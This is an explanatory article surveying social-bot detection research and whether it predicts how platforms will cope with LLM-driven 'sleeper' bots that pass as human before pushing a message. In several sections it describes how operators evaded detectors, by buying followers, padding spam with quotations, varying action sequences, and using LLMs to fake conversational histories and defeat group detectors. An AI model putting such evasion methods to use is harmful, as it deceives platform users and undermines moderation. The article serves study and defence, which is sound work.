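# Does the history of spambot detection predict how platforms will fare against LLM-driven sleeper bots?

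## What spambots, detectors and sleeper bots are

A social bot is a social-media account that presents itself as a person but is run wholly or partly by software. Researchers have published methods for finding such accounts since about 2010, most of them for Twitter (now X), and operators have been changing their bots to evade those methods for about as long. In this repeated detect-then-evade cycle, a detector works until operators alter their bots, and then someone builds a new detector. Operators can now also use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write posts. An account run this way can chat like any other user for months and then start pushing a message. Whether the history of detection is a useful guide to such accounts depends largely on which part of that history is considered.

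### Bots and spambots

Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) attributes this to the mix of disciplines involved, since computer scientists define bots by their automation and activity, while social scientists define them by their political or social effects. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) gives a common starting definition, in which a social bot is an algorithm that produces content and interacts with people on social media while trying to emulate them and possibly change how they behave. The Twitter account @big_ben_clock, which posts every hour in imitation of the bell, is fully automated but falls outside this definition because it doesn't try to pass as a person. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) includes accounts that algorithms control only in part. Accounts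 that combine software and human control are common and are usually called "cyborgs", though *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) notes that no one has specified how much automation makes an account a cyborg. The same paper suggests "sockpuppet" for a fake persona that a human runs by hand.

"Spambot" once meant a hijacked computer that sent junk email. On social media it means a social bot that spreads unsolicited promotion, scams or propaganda. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) instead reserves "social bot" for accounts that imitate people closely and puts spam bots, which hardly imitate anyone, in a separate class. An LLM-driven bot is a social bot that uses a large language model to write its posts and sometimes to choose its actions (reply, like, follow or do nothing).

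### How detectors work

An account-level detector judges each account by itself, usually with a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into classes from labelled examples and can only be as current as those examples. The best-known is Botometer, a public tool that Indiana University released in 2014. The version that Yang and colleagues describe computed more than 1,000 features from a Twitter account's public data, covering its profile, friends, retweet and mention network, language, sentiment and timing. A random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, then classified the account, and the raw score was the share of trees that labelled it a bot. The training data held about 57,000 accounts labelled "bot" and 31,000 labelled "human".

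A group detector looks for accounts that are too similar or too coordinated for chance to explain. One method that Cresci describes encodes each account's history as a string, with a letter for each action, and searches for long sequences that many accounts share. Other methods compare the timing of posts. Even if each of an operator's five hundred bots looks plausible on its own, a group detector can catch them if they all repost the same things in the same order.

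A group detector that compares every account with every other has to check about 500 billion pairs in a population of one million. Fans, activists and party members also coordinate, and in 2020 Cresci knew of no computational method for telling their coordination from the inauthentic kind. Even so, in his count of 236 published detectors, new group detectors overtook new account-level ones in 2018.

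### Published detectors, platform enforcement and the user's eye

Arguments over whether bots can be detected often fail to distinguish between published academic detectors, platforms' private enforcement and ordinary users' ability to spot fakes. Each relies on different information, and success or failure at one does not imply the same for the others.

Academics see only what a platform makes public. Gorwa and Guilbeault note that researchers lack IP addresses, sign-in emails and browser fingerprints. The platform has these and can act on them in bulk. Twitter said in 2017 that it was catching more than 450,000 suspicious logins a day. So Twitter may still catch a bot that gets a low score from Botometer.

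Conversely, a platform may leave up accounts that outsiders find easily. In *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, Elmas (2023) followed bots that pushed slogans onto Turkey's trending list by posting in unison and immediately deleting the posts. A two-rule test identified the fake trends almost without error. Researchers had disclosed the attack to Twitter twice, yet it was still going on in 2023, and 59% of the bots in the main sample still had accounts that February. A high survival rate (the share of a known set of accounts still active after a given time) can therefore mean that the platform was unwilling to act or left a vulnerability unfixed, not necessarily that it couldn't detect the bots.

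Users have the least information for identifying bots. Yang and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 66% of Americans had heard of social bots but many doubted they could recognise one. This weakness also affects academic tools, because human coders supply many of the labels used to train classifiers.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Recall is the share of bots that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots. The false positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that the detector flags. A detector with high recall and a low false positive rate can still have poor precision because genuine accounts outnumber bots.

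Take 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1% are bots: 10,000 bots and 990,000 people. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 9,000 of the bots and 9,900 of the people. Its precision is 9,000 / 18,900, or about 48%. More than half of the accounts it flags belong to real users. In general, if *p* is the share of bots, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate,

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

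With recall held at 90%, the result swings widely with the other two numbers:

| Share of bots | False positive rate | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1% | 10% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 15% | 1% | 135,000 | 8,500 | 94% |

The 8% case is plausible. *Detecting and Characterizing Bots that Commit Code* (2020) reports the same figure for automated accounts on software repositories. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Gallwitz and Kreil ran Botometer on the Twitter accounts of known people. In April 2018, at the usual threshold, it classified 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure for Congress had dropped to 0.4%, possibly because Botometer's makers had added those accounts to the training data, but it still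 classified 12% of Nobel laureates and 17.7% of Reuters journalists as bots. Politicians and journalists are not typical users, so these rates are weak evidence about the average account, but they show that 1% can't be taken for granted.

The share of accounts that are bots is also disputed. Botometer's makers took an earlier estimate that 15% of Twitter accounts were bots and built it into the probability they report to users. Gallwitz and Kreil object that a study using the tool to count bots therefore assumes the number it is trying to measure.

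A platform can reduce wrongful suspensions by requiring stronger evidence before it acts, but it will usually miss more bots as a result. How many more it misses depends on how much the bots' behaviour overlaps with people's, and sleeper bots are designed to make that overlap as large as possible.

### Two meanings of "sleeper"

Doshi, Novacic and colleagues (2024), at the University of Southern California, coined the term "sleeper social bot" in *Sleeper Social Bots* for an account that passes as human. Such a bot does not have to lie dormant first, although the name comes from the Cold War sleeper agent, who lived undercover until it was time to act. The bots they built argued their assigned positions throughout 20-minute sessions on a private server.

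The other meaning is an account that stays harmless until its operator activates it. Such accounts predate LLMs. Takacs and McCulloh (2019), in *Dormant Bots in Social Media*, found accounts that posted nothing but had large networks of followers and friends, positioned around the 2018 US Senate election. CyberScoop's *Russian Twitter bots lay dormant for months before impersonating activists* describes similar dormancy in accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm. In Elmas's Turkish data, 65% of the bots that Twitter had not suspended joined their first attack more than a year after creation, and new batches became active around the time of each purge. He infers that operators, or the dealers who supply them, keep accounts in reserve. One reason to do so is that older accounts sell for more, according to *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of 'Star Wars' botnet in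 Twitter* (2017).

Journalists and campaigners use the word "sleeper" even more loosely. Chopra (2024), in *'Sleeper agent' bots on X fuel US election misinformation, study says*, reported on nearly 1,200 X accounts that the American Sunlight Project, a Washington research group, called sleeper agents because they had evaded detection for years, some for as many as 15. The accounts were active during that time and had produced more than 100 million posts, though some mixed in sports and cryptocurrency as cover.

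A sleeper bot, in the stricter sense, is an account that passes as an ordinary user for a long time and pushes its operator's message only later or only occasionally. These accounts matter most for whether the history of spambot detection predicts how platforms will fare.

Language models help bots pass as human by letting them hold a conversation. Earlier bots repeated stock phrases or other people's posts, and a look through their history exposed them. Doshi and colleagues' bots kept up a persona and answered objections as they came. In *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, a survey from 2023, Ferrara (2026) expects detectors that rely on linguistic features to struggle for this reason.

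An LLM can give a sleeper bot a believable past while it waits. A silent account with thousands of followers is unusual, and a program can look for such accounts. An LLM can fill the silence with months of small talk, different for every account, at little cost. But it can't make an account older, so somebody still has to register the account and wait. Registration also leaves traces. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found more than a hundred abnormal bursts of account creation on Twitter over ten years, and the accounts from those bursts were more likely to be bots. A platform could see such a burst before any of the accounts had posted.

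### Five claims inside the question

"The past predicts the outcome" is really several claims, and some could hold while others fail.

1. Any fixed detector decays. Left unchanged, it catches a shrinking share of the bots in circulation. Yang and colleagues expect even the most advanced algorithm to fail once its training data are out of date.
2. Defenders find a new signal. Group similarity took over when the features of single accounts weakened. The claim would fail if LLM-driven bots left nothing usable behind.
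3. The delay between the failure of an old signal and the discovery of a new one stays similar. Cresci describes detection as reactive: researchers and platforms first notice misbehaviour, then design and deploy a response, and the bots operate freely in the meantime. Sleeper bots put pressure on this claim in particular, because there is no misbehaviour to notice until they wake.
4. Group signals outlast account signals. Cresci argues that a coordinated botnet leaves more traces than a single sophisticated bot does. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect groups of LLM-driven agents to vary their slang and posting rhythms enough to slip past detectors that look for synchrony.
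5. The cost to operators stays low. Cresci calls the cost of making and running bots in bulk negligible, and gives a price of $12 per 1,000 for the cheapest fake followers. An account with a year of convincing conversation behind it may be a dearer product, or LLMs may make it nearly as cheap.

Platforms lose outright if detectors decay and no new signal turns up, but if one turns up after about as long a delay as in the past, the stalemate of the 2010s continues.

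"Faring well" could mean fewer bots, less exposure of real users to what the bots post, or higher costs for operators, and a platform can improve on one of these without improving on the others. Twitter's purge of October and November 2021 disabled more than 10,000 of the bots that Elmas tracked. Fake entries fell from about 30% of Turkey's top daily trends to 10% by March 2022, then climbed back to 20% by November. The purge was therefore a large success in the number of bots removed, but it reduced exposure only partly and for some months. Exposure can also be low while bots are plentiful. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think technical defences should aim to make attacks more expensive to run and more likely to be discovered, rather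 than to provide foolproof prevention.

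## The record of bots outliving their detectors on Twitter, 2009 to 2020

Most research on spambot detection has studied Twitter, and many of the studies came from Texas A&M University and the Italian National Research Council in Pisa. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, by Stefano Cresci of the Pisa group, sorts the bots in these studies into three waves. Simple bots filled Twitter until about 2011. Better-connected bots followed, and from about 2016 researchers reported "social spambots" that looked much like ordinary users. Each new wave got past detectors that had worked on the one before, mostly because operators spent a little more money or time making their bots look normal.

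### Simple bots, until about 2011

Lee, Caverlee and Webb (2010), in *Uncovering Social Spammers*, caught early spammers with "honeypots", decoy profiles that logged the accounts approaching them. In August and September 2009 their Twitter decoys collected 500 accounts. Many were easy to recognise, and some posted nearly the same tweet repeatedly, changing only the target's username. The signals that best separated spammers from other users were the number of links per tweet, the wording of the tweets and the age of the account. Similarity among an account's own tweets also helped. On a sample of 272 accounts, a classifier using all these signals was right 89% of the time.

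The classifier also worked outside the sample. Lee and colleagues ran it on random batches of 1,000 Twitter accounts, and it flagged about 20 in each. Human inspectors judged 75% of the flagged accounts in the first batch to be real spammers, and 82% in the third, after the researchers had added the newly found spammers to the training data. Stringhini, Kruegel and Vigna (2010) also had success against this generation of bots. For *Detecting Spammers on Social Networks*, they worked with Twitter, which deleted 15,857 spam profiles as a result of their detections.

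Some early spammers were subtler, though. Lee and colleagues describe "friend infiltrators" in data from 2009, accounts whose profiles and tweets looked legitimate. They followed many people, waited to gain followers, and only then began posting pornographic or commercial material, much as a sleeper bot would.

The same paper contains an early hint that detectors go stale. On MySpace, the best classifiers scored about 99% in controlled tests. When Lee and colleagues applied a classifier to a wider crawl of MySpace profiles, only about 70% of the profiles it flagged were spam. They attribute the drop to timing, because their decoys had collected spam in late 2007 and the crawl dated largely from 2006. But spammers made up 62% of the controlled sample and far less of the crawl, which would lower precision by itself, so the drop is only weak evidence that detectors go stale.

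### Bought followers and diluted spam, 2011 to 2013

The main evidence on the second wave comes from Chao Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2013), in *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*. (The first author of the Botometer paper is a different Yang.) They collected 485,721 Twitter accounts and labelled 2,060 of them as spammers, counting only accounts that repeatedly posted links to phishing sites or malware. They rebuilt four published detectors, including Lee's, and ran them on the data. The best found 78% of the spammers and the worst 61%.

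The spammers that slipped through had follower counts and tweet counts closer to those of Twitter accounts in general than to those of other spammers. Their operators had several cheap ways to get there:

- Websites sold followers for between half a cent and five cents each. Twitter limited how many people an account could follow beyond 2,000 unless it had enough followers itself, and about $50 was enough to get round the limit.
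- Some spammers posted famous quotations between their scam links, which lowered the share of tweets with links.
- Free software reworded a message hundreds of times, so an account's tweets no longer matched one another.

Chao Yang and colleagues put the operator's side of this into a simple formula. The robustness of a feature *F* is

*R*(*F*) = *C*(*F*) − *P*(*F*),

where *C* is what it costs the operator to evade the feature and *P* is the profit from the spam that then gets through. Suppose a detector flags any account with links in more than 10% of its tweets, and an operator wants to post 50 scam links. The account needs 500 tweets in all, so the operator must add 450 harmless ones. With software doing the posting, that costs almost nothing, and the feature has low robustness.

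They therefore looked for signals that an operator could not control alone. One was the local clustering coefficient, which measures how many of an account's neighbours are also connected to each other. If an account has *K* neighbours with *e* links among them, the coefficient is 2*e* / (*K*(*K* − 1)). Ten neighbours could have 45 links among them, so 18 links give a value of 0.4. The coefficient tends to be higher for a real person, whose friends and colleagues often know one another, than for a spammer who follows strangers in bulk. Another signal was betweenness centrality, which is high for an account that connects people who otherwise have no short path between them, as a spammer does by following strangers at random.

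A third signal compared the number of accounts a user followed with those accounts' median follower count. Because it used the median, a bot couldn't evade it by following a few celebrities. Other signals measured how much of an account's activity came from automated posting tools.

They combined their ten new features with eight old ones. With the old features alone, a random forest found 74% of the spammers, with a false positive rate of 1.3%. Adding the new ones raised recall to 85% and cut the false positive rate to 0.4%. When they tried a classifier on 3,500 fresh accounts, it flagged 70, of which 37 posted spam and 25 looked like suspicious advertisers.

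Some of these features only worked against operators in a hurry. Chao Yang and colleagues ranked account age among the four hardest features to evade, partly because established accounts were expensive (they cite a bid of $1,550 for one with about 1,390 followers). They ranked the clustering and betweenness measures just as high, reasoning that spammers follow strangers indiscriminately to find victims. But an operator willing to wait can let an account age instead of buying an old one, and can use that time to build a network of real people who follow it back. The next wave of bots had such networks, and many of those bots posted no malicious links.

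### The Rome election bots

The best-described bots of the third wave promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome, in an election that Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) date to 2014 in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*. The candidate, a runner-up, had hired a social media marketing firm, which used almost 1,000 automated accounts to publicise his policies. Each profile had a short biography, a location and a stolen photograph, often of an attractive young woman. Each account had thousands of followers and friends, most of them genuine users.

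Each of these accounts usually posted a few tweets a day, mainly quotations from famous people, songs and YouTube videos. Whenever the candidate tweeted, all the accounts retweeted him within a few minutes, which spread his messages well beyond his own followers and inflated his engagement figures.

These were sleeper bots in the stricter sense. Each account's history looked normal, because plenty of people like quotations and retweet a politician. The bots were exposed because hundreds of accounts with little else in common retweeted the same politician within minutes of each other. The researchers compared the accounts' timelines and certified 991 as bots, about half of all the accounts that had retweeted him.

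The Rome case shows that timing can expose sleepers once they act together. It is not evidence that anyone could have found them earlier, because the researchers collected the accounts after the retweeting had begun. *Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) reports that dozens of people tried to talk to the bots, usually by replying to one of the quotations, and that none ever got an answer. An LLM-driven bot could have replied to all of them, so later bots need not share this weakness.

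### What Twitter, the crowd and the detectors caught

*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* is the fullest test of how this wave fared. Besides the Rome accounts, it covers two groups of social spambots. One group of 3,457 accounts spent months promoting Talnts, a mobile app for hiring artists. Nearly all of its tweets were harmless, but a bot occasionally suggested that a particular user buy the premium version. The other group, of 464 accounts, mixed ordinary tweets with links to products on Amazon.

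For comparison, Cresci and colleagues used four sets of "traditional" spambots: 1,000 spammers from Chao Yang's training data, two groups of accounts that advertised jobs (1,128 and 433 accounts), and 100 accounts that sent people scam links. They also bought 3,351 fake followers from three online shops in April 2013. Their human sample was 3,474 accounts whose owners had answered a simple question from the researchers.

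They first checked which accounts were still on Twitter after several years. Twitter's API returned different error codes for accounts suspended by the platform and accounts deleted by their owners, so they could tell the two apart.

| Group | Still active | Suspended by Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine accounts | 96.5% | 0.1% |
| Rome election bots | 95.2% | 4.6% |
| Talnts bots | 96.1% | 3.8% |
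| Amazon bots | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Chao Yang's spammers | 88.9% | 8.6% |
| Scam-link bots | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Bought fake followers | 25.4% | 73.5% |

The Amazon bots outlasted the accounts of real people. Twitter had removed most of the fake followers and nearly all the scam-link bots, so it was able to act on some kinds of account. But it missed old bots as well as new ones. Almost nine in ten of Chao Yang's spammers, which dated from 2009 on average, were still active too.

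*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* summarises these results as removal rates of 5% for newer bots and 60% for older ones. The 60% holds only if fake followers count as older bots. Twitter had suspended 2,647 (59%) of the 4,451 traditional spambots and fake followers in the survival test. Without the fake followers, it had suspended 185 of 1,100, or 17%, and more than half of those 185 were the scam-link bots. The record therefore suggests that removal depended more on a bot's type than on when it appeared. Twitter removed crude accounts and left passable ones alone, whether or not it had recognised them.

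In the second test, Cresci and colleagues examined whether people could do better. They recruited 247 Twitter users from 42 countries through the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower to label 4,428 accounts as spambot or genuine. Three people judged each account, and the majority decided the label. The majority correctly labeled 92% of the genuine accounts and 91% of the traditional spambots, but only 24% of the social spambots. Of the 1,393 social spambots in the final count, the majority labeled 1,065 as genuine.

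The contrast between the 91% detection rate for traditional spambots and the 24% rate for social spambots is a little exaggerated. Contributors had to pass a screening test built from easy cases, including traditional spambots from Chao Yang's data. The test excluded people who were bad at spotting traditional spambots, which helped produce the 91%. No such selection affected the 24%, which is about half the rate expected from random guessing. The contributors also judged accounts one at a time, whereas the researchers had found the bots by comparing many accounts side by side.

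The third test benchmarked detectors on two sets of accounts, each half bots and half genuine accounts. Test set 1 included the 991 Rome bots, and test set 2 included the 464 Amazon bots. BotOrNot, in the table below, is the earlier name of Botometer.

| Method | Recall on Rome bots | Recall on Amazon bots |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's own enforcement | 0.094 | 0.004 |
| Crowd contributors | 0.080 | 0.509 |
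| BotOrNot | 0.208 | 0.950 |
| Chao Yang's classifier | 0.170 | 0.409 |
| Clustering, mostly on text (Miller) | 0.358 | 0.306 |
| Clustering on links, hashtags, mentions and retweets (Ahmed) | 0.944 | 0.935 |
| Digital DNA | 0.972 | 0.858 |

(Twitter's 0.094 is twice the 4.6% in the survival test. The study leaves the difference unexplained, but either figure is very low.)

Chao Yang's classifier had found about 85% of the spammers it was designed for, but it found only 17% of the Rome bots. BotOrNot did hardly better. Both tools classify each account separately, and the Rome bots looked normal when examined that way. But BotOrNot found 95% of the Amazon bots, which the same researchers count as part of the same wave, and beat the group method on them. The researchers ran no benchmark on the Talnts bots, the largest of the three groups.

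Comparing accounts with each other did not guarantee success either. Miller's method clustered similar accounts, but 95 of its 126 features came from the text of tweets, and the bots' text consisted largely of other people's words. Ahmed's method, from 2013, used seven features, none of them based on wording. It originally put every account into a single cluster and worked only after the researchers replaced its clustering step. The methods that scored high compared what accounts did and used little or no information about how they wrote.

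### How digital DNA works

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2016), in *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection*, introduced the group method that did best on the Rome bots. The method represents each account's history as a string of letters and compares the strings.

The first step is to write down an account's actions in order, with A for an ordinary tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet. Only the sequence counts, so the method uses neither the words of the tweets nor the time on the clock. Here are five invented accounts with ten actions each:

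| Account | Actions |
|---|---|
| Bot 1 | CATTATTATA |
| Bot 2 | AAATTATTAT |
| Bot 3 | ATTATTATCC |
| Person 1 | ACCATACTCA |
| Person 2 | CTCAACCTAC |

The second step is to find the longest common substring, meaning the longest unbroken run of letters that appears in several strings. The three bots' strings all contain ATTATTAT, which is eight letters long. The two people's strings share only CTCA.

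Next, the method repeats the search for every group size *k*, finding the longest run that at least *k* accounts share. In the example, the longest run has length 8 for two or three accounts. It drops to 2 for four accounts, because any group of four must include a person, and stays at 2 for five, because all five contain TA. The resulting curve can never rise, since any run that four accounts share is also shared by three.

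The last step is to cut the curve where it falls most steeply, which here is between three and four accounts. The method labels the accounts that share the long run as bots and the rest as genuine. It needs no labelled examples, so it has no training data that could go out of date.

Real strings can be up to 3,200 letters long. In the Rome botnet, Cresci and colleagues found 400 accounts that shared a run of 774 actions. In the mixed test set, the length of the shared run dropped steeply just before the group reached 1,000 accounts. Labeling the accounts before that drop as bots caught 963 of the 991 bots and wrongly flagged 18 genuine users.

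Those 18 amount to a false positive rate of about 1.9%. At the same rates, if only 1% of accounts were bots, about a third of the flagged accounts would be bots. Cresci and colleagues mainly intended the method for narrower groups, such as everyone who retweeted a certain candidate, where bots can easily make up half the accounts. They also tested it with 50 to 500 bots among 5,000 accounts, and it did worse as bots became scarcer. The researchers had labelled the bots by looking for similarities between accounts, which favours a detector that does the same.

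They also tested an obvious countermeasure by randomly reordering each bot's actions 1,000 times. The shared runs became shorter but still stood out clearly from those of real users, because the bots relied heavily on one kind of action while people mixed tweets, replies and retweets almost evenly. The method was therefore partly detecting this repetitiveness, which shuffling does not change.

They acknowledge that a bot with a more varied mix of actions might escape detection. To catch such bots, they propose looking for the longest common *subsequence*, which keeps the order of actions but allows gaps. The strings ATCTA and AATTA have no common run longer than two letters, yet both contain A, T, T, A in that order. They had not tested this version against bots built to evade it.

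An LLM that only writes a bot's posts would leave its digital DNA unchanged, because the method codes a witty original tweet and a copied quotation alike as A. If the LLM also decided when to reply, retweet or stay silent, it could give each account a different and more human mix of actions, leaving much less similarity between accounts for the method to detect.

### The move to groups, and the argument that defence always lags

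Digital DNA was one of many group methods. Several research teams had independently begun publishing them in 2012 and 2013, some looking for accounts that followed the same people in lockstep and others for accounts that acted at the same moments. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* counts 236 detectors, and new group detectors overtook new account-level ones in 2018. Facebook and Twitter also publicly acknowledged the importance of "coordinated inauthentic behavior" that year. The yearly number of new detectors using the older supervised approach, which learns from labelled examples, still kept rising from 2012 onwards. Unsupervised methods, which need no labels, appeared in 2013 and levelled off around 2017.

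Cresci acknowledges that a small, loosely coordinated group of bots may leave too few traces for a group detector to identify it. An operator who can achieve the same effect with fewer, better bots could therefore evade this kind of detection.

He argues more broadly that reactive defence always leaves defenders a step behind, partly because most machine-learning methods assume that future data will resemble the training data and that nobody is trying to deceive them. Bot operators break both assumptions, so the excellent scores in published papers, including his own, overstate how well detectors work in practice. As a sign of the lag, he notes that the influence of bots did not seem to fall as the number of detectors grew.

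That last observation proves little, since a published detector reduces nobody's influence unless a platform uses it. The rest of the argument fits the Rome case reasonably well. The researchers date the election to 2014, and the first paper on digital DNA came out in February 2016. The argument fits the survey's chronology less well. If group detectors date from 2012 and 2013 and the third wave from 2016, the detectors existed about three years before the bots they were needed for. (The dates of the waves are uncertain, as the Amazon accounts were created in 2011 on average.) Ahmed's method, which found 94% of the Rome bots once the researchers had modified it, was also from 2013. So part of the delay was in recognising that such accounts existed and that a different kind of tool would find them, and sleeper bots could prolong that part.

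Trying to anticipate the bots had not worked well either. Chao Yang and colleagues had ranked features by how hard they would be to evade and built a classifier using some of the hardest. It failed on the Rome and Amazon accounts, and Cresci and colleagues concluded that the bots "did not evolve in the way that Yang et al. imagined".

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2019), from largely the same Italian group, proposes simulating future spambots instead of imagining them. It starts from the digital DNA of known spambots and uses genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary a set of candidates and keep the most successful, to generate strings that might evade detection. Defenders could then prepare for such bots before any operator builds them. But the simulation can only rearrange the tweets, replies and retweets that the strings record. It could produce a bot that replies more often, but it could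 not show what happens when the replies are good enough to keep a conversation going.

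## Whether that record shows bots evolving or datasets differing

The three-wave story rests on comparisons between collections of accounts that different teams gathered at different times and in different ways. When a detector does well on one collection and badly on the next, the bots may have evolved, or the collections may differ for other reasons. Several studies have since tested detectors on data from outside their original datasets, and given the results, the evidence that bots evolved looks weaker than it did in 2017.

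### Detectors that ask one question

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, tested how hard it is to tell bots from people in the standard Twitter datasets. They used decision trees that sorted each account by asking at most four yes/no questions. On nine of the ten datasets with a published score to compare, the trees came within ten percentage points of the best detector, and on seven they came within five. If the bots in these datasets were hard to tell from people, such a simple method should have done far worse than the neural networks and large ensembles in the literature. Six of the datasets appear below.

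| Dataset | Questions per account | Accuracy | Gap to best detector | Balanced accuracy after training on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci 2017 (includes the Rome bots) | 1 | 98% | 2 points | 0.84 |
| US midterms 2018 | 1 | 97% | 1 point | 0.77 |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 82% | 5 points | 0.55 |
| Texas A&M honeypots 2011 | 2 | 91% | 8 points | 0.57 |
| Gilani 2017 | 3 | 77% | 9 points | 0.52 |
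| RTbust 2019 | 4 | 71% | 22 points | 0.53 |

A detector trained on the 2017 dataset can score almost perfectly by learning whether an account has tweeted the word "earthquake". The dataset's human accounts came from an earlier project on tracking natural disasters through Twitter. An automated account replied to people who had tweeted about an earthquake to ask about their situation, and those who answered became the dataset's verified humans.

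Other datasets had similar flaws. For TwiBot-20, the single question was whether Twitter had verified the account, and the dataset's makers had automatically labelled verified accounts as human. In the honeypot data, much of the accuracy came from the account's creation date, because the decoys ran for about eight months from December 2009 and caught very few spammers with accounts much older than that. Simple rules worked least well on RTbust, but its makers had identified the bots by their retweet timing, which Hays and colleagues did not have.

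Hays and colleagues offer the trees as evidence of what a larger and more opaque model might be relying on when it gets a high score on the same data, not as working detectors. They blame the way researchers collected and labelled the accounts.

The earthquake flaw casts doubt on any detector trained on the 2017 data. But it can't explain why BotOrNot and Chao Yang's classifier missed most of the Rome bots, because both were trained on other datasets and recall is measured only on the bots.

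### Moving a detector to another dataset

Hays and colleagues produced the last column of the table by training random forests on all but one of the datasets and testing them on the remaining one. Balanced accuracy averages the share of bots and the share of humans labelled correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores for six of the ten held-out datasets were between 0.52 and 0.57. The datasets with scores of 0.77 and above share accounts with the training data or come from teams with similar collection methods.

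Even accounts of one supposed type differed by dataset. Given spammers from seven datasets, a four-question tree could usually name the dataset an account came from, with a balanced accuracy of 0.75 where guessing would give less than 0.15. (The Rome bots, for one, tweeted in Italian.)

The forests in the transfer test used only four facts about each account, such as its follower count, so their results are weak evidence of how a detector with a thousand features would perform. Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) had already run a richer test in *LOBO*, short for "leave one botnet out". They gathered more than 1.5 million bots in some 20 groups and computed 30 features for each account. They then trained a classifier on every group but one and checked how much of the missing group it caught. With 500 accounts from each group, the classifier scored 94% on average when it had examples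 of the target group, but caught only 57.5% when it had none.

Results for individual groups varied widely around that average. The classifier caught 98% of one group that was not in its training data, the "Bursty Bots", which sent out malicious links right after registration and then went silent. It caught under 1% of another, the Talnts bots. With only 32 Talnts bots added to its training data, it caught 95% of the rest.

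*Evaluation of social bot detection models* (Torusdağ, Kutlu and Selçuk, 2022) compared four detectors using 20 public datasets. Two were supervised classifiers that rely mostly on profile data. Their accuracy was 92% to 99% on the kind of data their developers had used, but 24% to 88% on other datasets.

The third detector was Digital DNA, the group method that did best on the Rome bots. Torusdağ and colleagues first ran it on genuine accounts mixed with the Rome and Amazon bots and got an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.95, matching the published result. When they added the Talnts bots, which the 2017 benchmark had left out, the score fell to 0.31. They conclude that bots do not always behave alike, as the method assumes they do. The Talnts accounts had also tweeted little, about 124 times each against roughly 1,600 for the Rome bots, so there was less history in which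 a long shared sequence of actions could appear. Whatever the cause, comparing accounts as a group did not prevent the drop when the dataset changed, even though the new bots were supposedly of the same generation.

Botometer, the fourth detector, seems to have worked best across different datasets, with the highest score in 30 of 42 pairings of training and test data. But Torusdağ and colleagues had to copy its scores from its makers' own papers, and those scores varied widely, from 0.45 to 1.00 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

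### The reply to Hays

In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (March 2023), Cresci, Yang and colleagues, who include members of both the Pisa group and the Botometer team, responded to criticism of their data and tools. They accuse Hays and colleagues of factual and methodological errors, though some of the charges are better supported than others.

The objection about scope is sound, because Hays and colleagues tested only supervised detectors that judge accounts one by one, but drew conclusions about bot detection in general. Digital DNA does not learn from labels or use words, so it could not have learned the earthquake shortcut. A different team found that Digital DNA has its own transfer problem.

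Another objection in the reply is information leakage, meaning that the simple trees use clues, such as verified status, that would not help detect unknown bots. This mostly describes the finding rather than rebutting it. If the clues are in the data, complex detectors can use them too, and nobody can tell from a high score whether they did.

The eleven datasets date from 2011 to 2020, which makes them suitable for checking a historical claim. The complaint that they are obsolete is fair as a warning about today's bots. Researchers still use them, however. *RoGBot* (2025) tests its detector on the genuine accounts and social spambots of the 2017 collection, so its human examples are the people who tweeted about earthquakes.

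Cresci and colleagues also argue that bias in bot datasets is mostly unavoidable, because one operator's bots serve one goal and will resemble each other, and because nobody can draw a random sample from undiscovered botnets. This explains the bias among bots but not among humans, who have no common operator, yet a simple decision tree could often identify which of six datasets a human account came from. The point about undiscovered botnets is correct, and it supports a more pessimistic conclusion than the one Hays and colleagues reached. They hoped for better datasets, but if a representative dataset is impossible, no test score can show how a detector will perform against bots that are still hidden.

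Two of the reply's criticisms carry little weight. Hays and colleagues cite *LOBO* and say outright that bot researchers do not consider the problem solved, so the reply is wrong to say that they ignored earlier warnings and treated the field as if it believed otherwise. The reply also corrects their guess about which earthquake study the human accounts came from, but their final version names the right study, and the result is unchanged.

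The two sides agree on the central point. Cresci and colleagues accept that many datasets contain biases and that supervised detectors generalise poorly, and they regard both problems as already known.

### Botometer's false alarms and shifting scores

The reply is harsher on Gallwitz and Kreil, calling their figures for members of Congress and Nobel laureates cherry-picked. This criticism has some merit, and the two had also classified accounts that automatically post news headlines as human. A more careful test than theirs also gave poor results.

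Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected daily Botometer scores for 4,134 English and German accounts over three months in 2019. The sample included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, 955 bots, most of them self-declared, and 2,161 accounts from a labelled set that Botometer's makers had used to train it. They resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots and applied a score threshold of 0.76, taken from an earlier study of German parties.

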